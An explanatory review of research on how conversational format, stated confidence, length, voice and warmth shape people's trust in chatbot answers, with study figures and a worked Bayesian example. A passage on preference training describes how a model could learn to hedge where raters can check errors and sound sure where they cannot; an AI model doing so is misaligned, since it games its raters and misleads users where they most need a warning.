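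Rao and colleagues also measured electrical activity in the brain. The difference in response between ironic and literal replies was smaller for the AI than for a person, both soon after the key word (0.21 microvolts against 0.50) and from 450 to 900 milliseconds after it (0.35 against 0.62). Researchers associate the later response with the effort of working out a non-literal meaning, so Rao and colleagues conclude that people looked less hard for an intention behind the AI's words. But the later response was also smaller among participants who considered AI more trustworthy, which they interpret as a sign that these participants understood the irony more easily. Since a smaller response could mean either less effort to find an intention or easier understanding, what participants said about the replies is better evidence than their brain activity.

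The experiment does not settle the matter against Macrine, because its participants read other people's exchanges, while her argument concerns systems that respond to the user in real time. Rao and colleagues also describe a brain-scanning study in which people rated a chatbot and a human partner alike, yet a computer analysis could identify which partner they had been talking to from activity in brain regions involved in thinking about other minds. That fits the idea that brains handle the two differently even when people report no difference. The study leaves open whether the activity reflected a sense that the partner was artificial or a small difference in what the two partners wrote.

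Evidence from experienced users is mixed. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, Petrasch and Jucks (2026) tested whether people expect a chatbot to know things that only they know. They played recordings of ChatGPT's voice feature to 327 students in German-speaking countries. In one scenario, Hannah asks when the cafeteria closes, goes there on the chatbot's advice, and either gets in or finds it shut. Either way, she then says "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria" in the same neutral tone, so the chatbot cannot tell whether she got in.

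Across six such scenarios, students expected the chatbot to take the remark as sarcastic in 35.8% of answers when things had gone wrong and in 1.4% when they had gone well. Nearly two thirds of the students had extensive experience with chatbots, but neither experience nor frequency of use made a detectable difference. If people gradually stopped applying their habits for dealing with people to chatbots, the heavier users should have made the mistake less often.

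A simpler explanation, though, is that people tend to forget that others don't know what they know. These students may have made that mistake about the chatbot without otherwise treating it as a person. Petrasch and Jucks argue that people would not make it about an ordinary object, but they tested neither an object nor a human listener. Their participants also credited the chatbot with less understanding when predicting its next reply. In the bad-outcome scenarios, they chose a reply that recognised the sarcasm, such as an apology for the wrong information, only 17.7% of the time.

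Two other studies suggest opposite effects of experience. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it as less intimate, believable and likeable with each conversation. Macrine cites one by Colombatto and Fleming in which people who used ChatGPT more often were more inclined to think it conscious. The first study is better evidence about the effect of experience because it followed the same people over time, but it looked at only one chatbot. In the second, people may have used ChatGPT more because they already thought it had a mind. Overall, the evidence does little to support the claim that the social response is fixed and universal, and it is too limited to show how quickly the response fades, if it does.

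### Beliefs about machines

People have stock beliefs about machines as well as about people. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, calls such a belief the machine heuristic and uses it to explain both over-trust and under-trust in AI. The belief can be positive, that machines are accurate and objective, or negative, that they are mechanical and insensitive to feeling and nuance. Liao and Sundar have tested the negative version with AI systems.

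The same person can hold both beliefs and apply them to different tasks. She might trust a machine over an accountant to add up her expenses but refuse to let it judge her job application. The negative machine heuristic differs from algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithms that can follow seeing one make a mistake. Someone can think machines cannot understand grief without ever having seen one fail.

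If a user believes machines are precise, a terse answer with a red code may seem more reliable to her than four friendly paragraphs. This complicates the idea that people under-trust plain systems because those systems lack human cues. Under CASA, human-like cues should generally raise trust, whereas on Sundar's account their effect should depend on the task and on which belief the interface brings to mind.

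Some of these beliefs may come from experience with chatbots. Rao and colleagues describe an earlier study of brain activity in which readers reacted less strongly to nonsensical meanings and more strongly to grammatical errors when they thought a language model had written the sentence. They apparently expected the model's facts to be unreliable and its grammar to be good. Those expectations can help a reader avoid over-trust, because good grammar is poor evidence that a claim is true when the source is always grammatical.

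### How one rule can produce both errors

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how a single habit could produce over-trust and under-trust. For an answer written in a given style, it says:

P(right | style) = P(style | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(style | right) × P(right) + P(style | wrong) × P(wrong)]

P(right) is the chance that an answer is right before the user considers its style, and P(style | right) is how likely she thinks that style is when an answer is right. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and its user knows this. Dealing with people has led her to believe that 80% of right answers are fluent, but only 30% of wrong ones. She expects the rest, 20% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, to be terse.

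If 70 of 100 answers are right, she would expect 56 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones to be fluent, so she gives a fluent answer a 56 ÷ 65, or 86%, chance of being right. She would expect the other 14 right answers and 21 wrong ones to be terse, so she gives a terse answer a 14 ÷ 35, or 40%, chance of being right.

Those beliefs might be accurate about people. But if the system's designers chose its style, and it writes in that style whether it is right or wrong, the style carries no information about whether an answer is right. The two probabilities are equal and cancel out, leaving 70% for both the fluent and the terse version. The user therefore over-trusts the fluent version by 16 percentage points and under-trusts the terse one by 30. Her only error is to assume that style is as informative in a machine as in a person, since she knows the system's accuracy and her reasoning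 is otherwise correct.

The two errors also have different consequences. If she accepts any answer she thinks is more likely right than wrong, she will accept everything from the fluent version and make 70 correct decisions in 100, the same number as if she correctly believed it was right 70% of the time. But she will reject everything from the terse version and make only 30. Over-trust becomes dangerous when a mistake could do serious harm. If she wants to be at least 80% sure before combining two drugs, for example, she will act on the fluent answer when she should check it.

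She could in principle discover her mistake without knowing which answers are right. If her beliefs about style were correct, only about 65 of the 100 answers should be fluent, and the rest terse. If all 100 are fluent, she should suspect that the chatbot's fluency has nothing to do with whether it is right. People who learned the rule from experience might unlearn it this way, and the readers who expected good grammar and unreliable facts may have begun to. But if the response is as resistant to knowledge as Macrine argues, a user might notice the pattern and still find fluent answers more convincing.

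The result changes if the user holds the positive machine heuristic. Suppose she thinks 60% of a machine's right answers are terse, and 40% of its wrong ones. A terse answer would then raise her belief that the machine is right to 42 ÷ 54, or 78%. Experiments have to establish what users believe about style, because Bayes' rule shows only how those beliefs affect trust.

Distrust caused by a tool's record can also look the same as distrust caused by its style. Suppose years of false alarms have convinced a user that a drug checker is right only 40% of the time. If she ignores its style, she will give each warning a 40% chance of being right, the same as the user who distrusts terse answers. A researcher could tell the two apart by giving both users the same warnings in fluent prose. Only the user who distrusts terse answers should then trust the warnings more.

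## How conversational format, confident wording and length raise belief

Researchers keep an answer's content the same and change its style to test whether people treat style as evidence that the answer is right. They might show the same text as a chat reply and as an encyclopedia entry, begin it with "I am sure", or make it longer without making it more useful. The best experiments do this with both right and wrong answers, to see whether a style raises belief in all answers or only in false ones.

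### Why people believe what others tell them

Conversation would be very slow if people checked everything they heard. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that they rely on shared rules instead. Under one of these, the maxim of quality, speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for. If a stranger on a railway platform says the last train leaves at 11:40, most people assume she has seen a timetable. They may assume the same of a chatbot, even though it could have produced "11:40" just because such times often follow such questions.

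Grice's other maxims are to be relevant, to be clear and to say neither too much nor too little. *When the Bot Breaks the Script* (Xiang, Kim and Jensen, 2025) examines how AI replies that break these expectations affect the system's credibility and users' decisions to check. Chatbots are usually good at following these maxims, and users can see when a reply rambles or is irrelevant, but a false statement breaks the maxim of quality with no outward sign.

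*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) summarises the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until a clear cue makes them suspect deception. An obvious motive to lie could be such a cue, but a chatbot that is wrong about vitamin C has no such motive. The paper also describes a stronger theory, the Spinozan model, in which people accept a statement in the act of understanding it. Rejecting the statement is a separate step that takes time and effort, so tired or anxious readers may never take it.

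A meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, which Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite, found that people judging information online reject true statements more often than they accept false ones. This doesn't fit easily with either theory. Perhaps readers are wary of news and headlines but still believe a conversation partner by default. If so, a claim should become more believable when it appears in a conversation.

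### Fluency and detail

Fluent text might persuade people in two ways. Linguistic fluency is how smooth and well formed the text is, and readers can take it as a sign of an educated, careful writer. Processing fluency is how easy the text is to take in, and readers can mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Text can have one kind of fluency without the other. A tax statute may be grammatical but very hard to follow, while "Pill bad with beer" is ungrammatical but easy to follow.

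Researchers can make a text easier to process without changing its language, for example by enlarging the font or repeating the text. People tend to find a claim more believable when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found a weak form of this effect in their data. Participants tended to find a health claim less credible the newer it was to them (a correlation of −0.12).

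Length and detail can also suggest knowledge because inventing several paragraphs of plausible detail is hard work for a person, although a language model can do it in a few seconds.

### The same text as chat, speech and encyclopedia

In 2023 a German team ran two experiments, with 1,222 people in all, to test whether a conversational format by itself makes information more believable (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024, *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*). Some participants read short texts laid out as Wikipedia entries. Others watched a screen recording in which ChatGPT typed out the same words, or a video in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa spoke them.

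The topics included appendicitis, the Titanic and what to do if you meet a wolf. Each participant saw accurate texts on half the topics and texts with several errors on the other half. Some errors were contradictions that a reader could catch without knowing the subject. For example, the faulty wolf text included the advice to make loud noises so that the wolf would not notice you. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each text was.

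In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate texts from faulty ones when they heard them from Alexa than when they read them as encyclopedia entries (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008). The evidence that written chat has the same effect is weaker, because the difference from the encyclopedia was clear only in the second experiment (p = 0.212 in the first, p = 0.029 in the second). Removing the brand names for half the participants in the second experiment made no difference, so the effect does not depend on what people think of ChatGPT or Wikipedia.

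Anderl and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they had felt they were dealing with an intelligent being (social presence) and how easy the information had been to understand (processing fluency).

| | Voice | Chat | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence, experiment 1 | 3.41 | 3.72 | 2.49 |
| Social presence, experiment 2 | 3.26 | 3.53 | 2.56 |
| Processing fluency, experiment 1 | 5.61 | 5.95 | 5.97 |
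| Processing fluency, experiment 2 | 5.45 | 5.77 | 5.90 |

Neither processing fluency nor linguistic fluency can explain any difference in belief between chat and encyclopedia text, because the two were about equally easy to process and used identical words. Speech was the hardest to process, yet people found it at least as credible as chat. Social presence was about a point higher for both conversational versions, and people who felt more of it also gave higher credibility ratings.

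That makes social presence the best candidate, but the experiments did not establish that it was the cause. Anderl and colleagues did not manipulate it separately, and participants rated it only after they had judged all the texts, so someone who found the answers convincing may have concluded that an intelligent being was behind them. The recording itself may also have contributed, since a page is easier to look back over than a video of someone typing. Participants only watched other people's exchanges. Anderl and colleagues expect a stronger effect in real conversations but did not test this.

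When asked about sources in general, the same participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy than either kind of conversational agent. But they found individual pieces of information more credible when an agent delivered them.

### True and false health claims

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero ran a similar test in Poland with 405 people, most of them women and many of them students. Everyone read four health texts, presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a discussion forum post. Two texts correctly said that vitamin C supplements do not prevent infections and that a warm foot bath can help bring down a fever. Of the two false texts, one promoted drinking one's own urine as a treatment and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

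| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format made no detectable difference to ratings of the true claims (p = 0.51), but it clearly affected ratings of the false ones. People found false claims more credible in a chat than in an article, and more credible still on a forum. Even on the forum, the average rating stayed below the neutral point, so conversation weakened the typical reader's doubt that urine therapy works but did not remove it.

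The forum post, which came from a person, scored 0.28 points higher than ChatGPT (p = 0.032). This suggests that the conversational format raised belief, rather than the use of AI. If people had believed the false claims because they thought AI was objective or knowledgeable, ChatGPT should have scored highest. The comparison is imperfect because the forum page also displayed votes and a username that suggested medical expertise, while the article had a photograph, and any of these could have affected the ratings. With only two false claims, the result may also partly reflect those particular claims.

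Among people who saw the ChatGPT version, those who used chatbots often believed it about as much as those who didn't (a correlation of 0.01). This gives no sign that people learn to discount the conversational format by using it, although a single survey cannot show how anyone's judgement changed over time.

These results may arise because conversation makes people less likely to act on warning signs, such as a contradiction or a clash with what they already know. Only false texts contain such signs, so true texts would be unaffected. The results don't quite fit the simpler explanation that people assume a source which talks like a knowledgeable person must be knowledgeable, because that assumption should also raise belief in true claims. However, people in Anderl and colleagues' experiments reported about the same mental effort in every format, so if conversation does make them less alert,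 they don't seem to notice.

### More and less conversational chatbots

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar compared a chatty AI system with a less chatty one. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in reply. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

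People found the more conversational version more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the negative machine heuristic, the tendency to think of machines as mechanical and insensitive. The conversational style weakened that tendency. If they are right, the style removes a reason for distrust, which would also explain why a plain, machine-like system might get less trust than it deserves.

Liao and Sundar explained the same result differently in an earlier conference abstract, which describes an experiment with the same design and the same number of people. There they wrote that the conversational style raised trust by strengthening the social presence heuristic. The two explanations could both be true, since a user who feels that somebody is there may stop thinking of the system as a machine. But the evidence that style raised trust is stronger than the evidence for either explanation.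 And because every answer was false, the experiment cannot show whether the chatty style made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or more trusting of everything.

The assistant also differed in whether it warned participants about errors or let them check its claims. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Some had a button they could press to check the answer, others had to press it before continuing, and the rest had neither icon nor button. McVerry reports that nearly half of those with the optional button used it, and that trust fell only among people who pressed a button, not among those who saw only the icon. People who chose to check may have been more suspicious from the start, so the difference between them and everyone else probably overstates the effect of checking.

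### What users pick up from a model's answer

People can learn little about a particular answer from an adviser's conversational manner, but they could learn something useful if the adviser sounds surer of some answers than others. A language model's next-word probabilities contain such information. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to A, B, C and D. For open trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

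The researchers then gave users the model's answer with a written explanation, but not the probability. In the first experiment, 122 Americans judged how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

| Model | Discrimination by model's own confidence (AUC) | Discrimination by users (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
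| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model assigned the right one a higher probability about three times in four. Users picked out the right one about three times in five, compared with one in two by guessing. The explanations left out much of the useful information in the model's probabilities. Users also overestimated the accuracy of the answers, particularly on the multiple-choice questions, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at judging answers on it.

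The choice of questions accounts for some of that overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. As in the hotel-review experiment, people who expected the system's usual accuracy would have expected too much. The choice of questions does not explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, though.

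In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The explanations also came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones were about 115 words, the short ones 34, and the briefest, which gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, about nine.

Users' confidence fell with each step toward less certain wording, so they did respond to hedges. It also rose with length, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word replies. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that users were reading shallowly and taking length as a sign of accuracy. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the reasoning, though, and a physicist might well find the mistake in a long explanation of a physics problem.

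Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed their data to see what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the cases in which a participant had happened to see "not sure" when the model's confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was middling or "sure" when it was high. In those cases, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

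Participants' own answers did not improve, however. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who have no better answer and cannot look one up, though outside the laboratory they could ask someone else, such as a pharmacist.

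### Stated confidence in newer models

The models in those experiments are now old. Researchers have since mostly asked models to state their confidence, usually as a percentage, and the best models have become much better at it.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long known in people.

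One of their tests asks a model to guess the age at which someone will die, given the person's sex and current age. The model must also state the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real chance, so the researchers could make the task harder or easier without changing its subject. When the guess had to be within one year, the models gave an average chance of 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. Across all four ranges, ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence against a real chance of 52.8%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, averaged 53.5% confidence against a real chance of 54.2%.

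For a different set of 15 models, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. On 200 private questions, the best two models (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser would. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models. One volunteer is weak evidence of how well people in general would do. The score also doesn't measure calibration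 alone, because a model can lower it by getting more questions right.

Models' confidence continued to move closer to their accuracy in the summer of 2026. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, published in August 2026, compared the two for models spotting AI-generated faces. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. Of those tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.1 points, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

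Good calibration on one task does not guarantee it on another. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated how many of 100 mathematical conjectures it could resolve, although its confidence gave some indication of which were most promising. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Some models consistently stated higher confidence than others, so a user comparing two chatbots' percentages would mostly have learned which one was generally more confident.

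Users rarely see a model's confidence as a percentage; they usually see it expressed in words. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that information is lost when models put their confidence into words. On multiple-choice questions in seven languages, the models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by hedging phrases and then stated percentages. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against presenting confident language as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the task.

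Readers also differ over what hedges mean. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of several languages to estimate, as a percentage range, how confident an AI sounded in its answer. For English phrases, the range was about 23 percentage points wide on average. Japanese speakers read strongly confident phrases as less certain than speakers of the other languages did, and Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest phrases as more certain. Hedges that convey the right level of confidence to English speakers may therefore mislead Japanese or Italian speakers.

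### What hedges do to acceptance

A hedge helps users if it appears on wrong answers and not on right ones. *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 paper on how models explain their reasoning, cites earlier work in which a confident tone raised trust even in wrong answers and a hedged tone lowered it. Hedging every answer would therefore lower trust in right and wrong answers alike, as a blanket warning would.

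*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the effect of hedges depends heavily on where they are placed. In one version of its user study, the researchers hedged exactly those AI contributions they knew to be wrong, and people became better at telling right contributions from wrong ones. Their acceptance of wrong contributions fell from 59% without hedges to 34%, while their acceptance of right ones fell only slightly, from 79% to 74%.

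No deployed system can detect exactly when it is wrong. In another version, the system hedged based on its own uncertainty and missed some of its errors. People accepted 62% of the errors it had missed, compared with 56% when there were no hedges at all. The rise is small but unsurprising, because once a system expresses doubt about some answers, users can take the absence of a hedge to mean that an answer is reliable. A chatbot that is well calibrated on most subjects could therefore be especially misleading on the few where it isn't.

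### When wrong advice makes people surer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether access to AI makes people less likely to say they don't know an answer. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Little text online mentions such details, and the model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

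In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. They were 35% and 1% in a later experiment, where the AI's advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does in many search engines.

One of the experiments also measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. People without AI got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at 29.6 on average, so they were well calibrated if we read the ratings as percentages. People with AI got 10% right and rated their confidence at 75.9. The advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling gaps, since people who received it got fewer questions right than those who relied on memory.

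Paying people for accuracy helped a little. When participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, those with AI consulted it 4.9 times in six questions, down from 5.4, and got 17% right. They still declined to answer only 2% of the time. In a further experiment that repeated the payment rule before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% of the time for people with the same incentive but no AI. This suggests that people can hold back when the result matters to them, but that a few cents rarely makes them do so.

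Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people think they need less knowledge before they reply. Their experiments cannot show that fluency was responsible, because they compared AI answers only with no answers. A wrong answer in a friend's text message might have had the same effect. Participants also had little reason to expect such a high failure rate. The newer models the researchers tried got most of the questions right much of the time, so someone used to those models could reasonably have trusted the advice. The 66-point gap between confidence and accuracy measures how badly things go when a usually helpful tool fails without warning, not how far people over-trust chatbots in general.

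AI advice can also make people less confident. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment in which 440 people received a computer recommendation that disagreed with their own judgement. Their confidence fell when they thought the recommendation came from AI, and it fell further among those who rejected it. The most likely explanation for the difference from Marcoccia's study is that these people already had an answer, which the advice gave them a reason to doubt, while many of the people facing Marcoccia's film questions had no answer until the advice gave them one. People often turn to chatbots when they don't have an answer.

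### Why training can reward a confident style

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences could explain why models' explanations sound more confident than the models' own probabilities justify. People tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, so this training would make replies longer and more convincing even if they were no more accurate.

An invented example shows how training on raters' choices could make a model sound more confident. Suppose raters compare a confident and a hedged version of the same answer. They choose the confident version 60% of the time when they notice no error, and 10% of the time when they notice one. The model is right half the time, and raters notice one in five of its errors. In 100 comparisons, they notice no error in 90 (the 50 right answers and 40 of the wrong ones) and choose the confident version in 54 of those. They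 notice an error in the other ten and choose the confident version once. They therefore choose the confident version in 55 of the 100 comparisons, so training pushes the model towards confidence even though half its answers are wrong.

If the raters spotted four errors in five, the confident version would win only 40 comparisons and training would favour hedging. A model trained this way could therefore learn to hedge on subjects raters can check and to sound sure on those they can't, where users most need a warning.

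Some direct evidence supports this account. Terranova and colleagues cite earlier findings that base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or produce replies that raters prefer, are usually well calibrated. Further training can worsen their calibration because reward models, which predict the replies people will prefer, tend to score confident replies higher. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites a 2026 study by Xie and colleagues in which models trained to imitate example answers tended towards calibrated confidence, while those trained to maximise a reward became overconfident.

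Terranova and colleagues' own results are more mixed. As the account predicts, models trained to follow instructions had less well calibrated internal probabilities than their base versions. But the same training improved the calibration of the confidence they expressed in words and percentages, which is the kind users see. Base models may be bad at describing their own confidence until they are trained to answer questions.

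Steyvers and colleagues also offer an alternative explanation that does not involve raters. A model writes each word to fit the words before it, so once it has written "The answer is B", the most natural continuation is a confident-sounding case for B. Reasoning models work through the problem before giving an answer, which might be one reason they did better in Michael and colleagues' tests. Developers also use rewards to train reasoning models, so if those models can be nearly calibrated on some tasks, training on rewards need not make a model overconfident, and much depends on what developers reward.

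## What warmth, first-person speech and attributed minds do to trust

Besides the layout of an answer and how sure it sounds, developers choose whether a chatbot calls itself "I", whether it has a voice and a name, how much sympathy it shows and how readily it agrees with its user. These cues are informative when they come from people. A doctor who asks how a patient is coping probably wants him to get better, and a colleague who says "I checked" can be blamed if she didn't. If people apply the same rules to chatbots, each cue should make them trust a chatbot more and act on its answers more often. The evidence is much better for the first effect than for the second.

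### "I" and a synthetic voice

Apple's guidelines for its voice assistant Siri advised developers to avoid personal pronouns, whereas ChatGPT and similar systems call themselves "I". *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested whether first-person speech and a voice matter, with 2,165 American adults. Each participant asked a simulated language model 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. The replies began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some participants only read them, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

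The voice made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate. But it had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought relying on a wrong answer would be, or whether they said they would check elsewhere.

The word "I" had even less effect. It didn't make the system seem more human, and it changed perceived accuracy for only two of the five subjects. Answers about medication seemed more accurate and less risky with "I", while answers about careers seemed less accurate and more risky. The researchers speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on drugs, but made career advice sound like one person's opinion. They also suggest that participants may have stopped noticing an opening phrase they had seen many times.

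People who found the system more human-like rated it as more trustworthy, even though neither cue changed the trustworthiness ratings. This correlation is weak evidence that seeming human creates trust, because one of the five items on the human-likeness scale measured how competent the system seemed. Anyone impressed by its answers would have rated it higher on both measures.

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 1,485 of the same participants by age. The voice raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 12%, with no detectable difference between generations. The use of "I" had no detectable effect in this smaller sample. Because the data are the same, this is not an independent replication.

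The generations differed more. Participants aged 18 to 26 found the system the least human-like, and rated it less trustworthy and its answers less accurate than average. Those aged 58 to 77 found it more human-like than average, but they too rated its answers less accurate. This is hard to explain if people trust a system because it seems human. Cohn and colleagues suggest that older people may see a machine as human-like and still be cautious about information from technology.

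As far as the researchers knew, all the answers were correct, so the voice made people's ratings more accurate, while the wariness of the youngest and oldest participants made theirs less accurate. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a voice makes people believe wrong answers. Anderl and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of that danger because they included faulty texts, and people who listened to Alexa were worse at noticing the faults.

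The effect of a system's voice on what people do probably depends on how well the system performs. *Believing Anthropomorphism* describes an earlier experiment in which people invested more money with a system that spoke in a standard southern British accent than with one that had a regional accent, but only when the system was giving them good returns.

### Names, personas and bundles of cues

Designers usually combine several cues. In a 2014 experiment that Cohn and colleagues describe, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a human voice, a gender and the name "Iris" than when it had none of these. The result cannot show how much the name contributed, because the car got all three at once.

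In *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, Huo, Li and Lin (2026) tested a combination of human-like cues on 536 people in China who knew they were watching an AI. Everyone saw a video with the same sleep advice, a permanent "AI-generated" label and a medical disclaimer. In one version, a stylised 3D woman stood with her arms at her sides and began the advice almost immediately. In the other, a nearly photorealistic presenter greeted viewers, introduced herself as an AI and gestured as she spoke.

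The more human-like presenter gave viewers a clearly stronger sense of social presence, so the label did not prevent this. Her effect on trust is less certain. The study's model divided that effect into a direct part and an indirect part, which operated through social presence and then the presenter's credibility. The direct part was close to zero (−0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.11), and the indirect part was positive (0.20).

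Only the first step of that indirect route was experimental. Viewers rated the presenter's presence, her credibility and the information in the same sitting, so someone who found the advice convincing may have rated the presenter more highly because of it. Huo and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they cannot separate the effects of her face, gestures and greeting from each other or from the effect of her video being 28 seconds longer. They measured what viewers intended to do about their sleep, but not whether they did it.

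A persona can also suggest a role, such as nurse or friend, and people don't always prefer the friendlier one. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) describes a study of health coaching in which younger people bonded more with distant, expert-like agents and older people with agents that resembled a peer. In another study, emojis improved ratings of chatbots for mental wellbeing but worsened ratings of those for physical wellbeing. These results fit the idea that people want different qualities from different advisers.

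Degachi and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving 57 people one of two health-search personas, which differed in warmth and formality, and recording whether they opened the sources behind the answers. They found signs that persona affected how often people used the source pages, and that its effect on checking depended on how well people understood health information. The experiment is too small to settle either point.

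A broader review of the evidence gives little support to the idea that human-like systems generally earn more trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) covers 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, five of them on human-like qualities. In one of the five, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance did not affect trusting behaviour. In another, human-like explanations earned no more trust than other kinds. In a third, describing an adviser as human-like affected whether people took its advice, but this effect appeared only when the researchers adjusted for how competent the adviser seemed.

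In the clearest positive result, existing users of a virtual assistant who saw it as more human-like also believed more strongly that it kept its commitments. But the study did not vary the assistant, so they may have seen it as human-like because they trusted it. In the remaining study, warmth led to more trust than competence when a chatbot looked and sounded human, and the reverse was true when it seemed machine-like.

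Five studies averaging 197 participants may easily have missed small effects. More troubling, 24 of the 33 studies in the review measured trust only by asking people about it, so most of this literature cannot show whether a cue changes what people do.

### Warmth and empathy

Users may take warmth as a sign that a chatbot cares about them, and perhaps that it has answered carefully. *The Decision to Verify* tested whether this makes people accept more of its answers. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The answer is Colombia, but the chatbot sometimes said Venezuela. Participants could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

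To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers. It added emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The contrast was modest, since people rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (log-odds coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030). Yet warmth did not detectably reduce the number of questions people got right. This is possible because each question had three wrong options, and some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong answer.

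The researchers conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But the estimated effect was almost the same when the chatbot was right (0.66, p = 0.057). The two results fall just on either side of the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is no reason to think they differ. Warmth probably made people readier to accept any answer, without much changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones (their "discrimination", in signal detection theory). Whether that does harm depends on how often the chatbot is right, and this one was wrong far more often than most chatbots would be on everyday questions.

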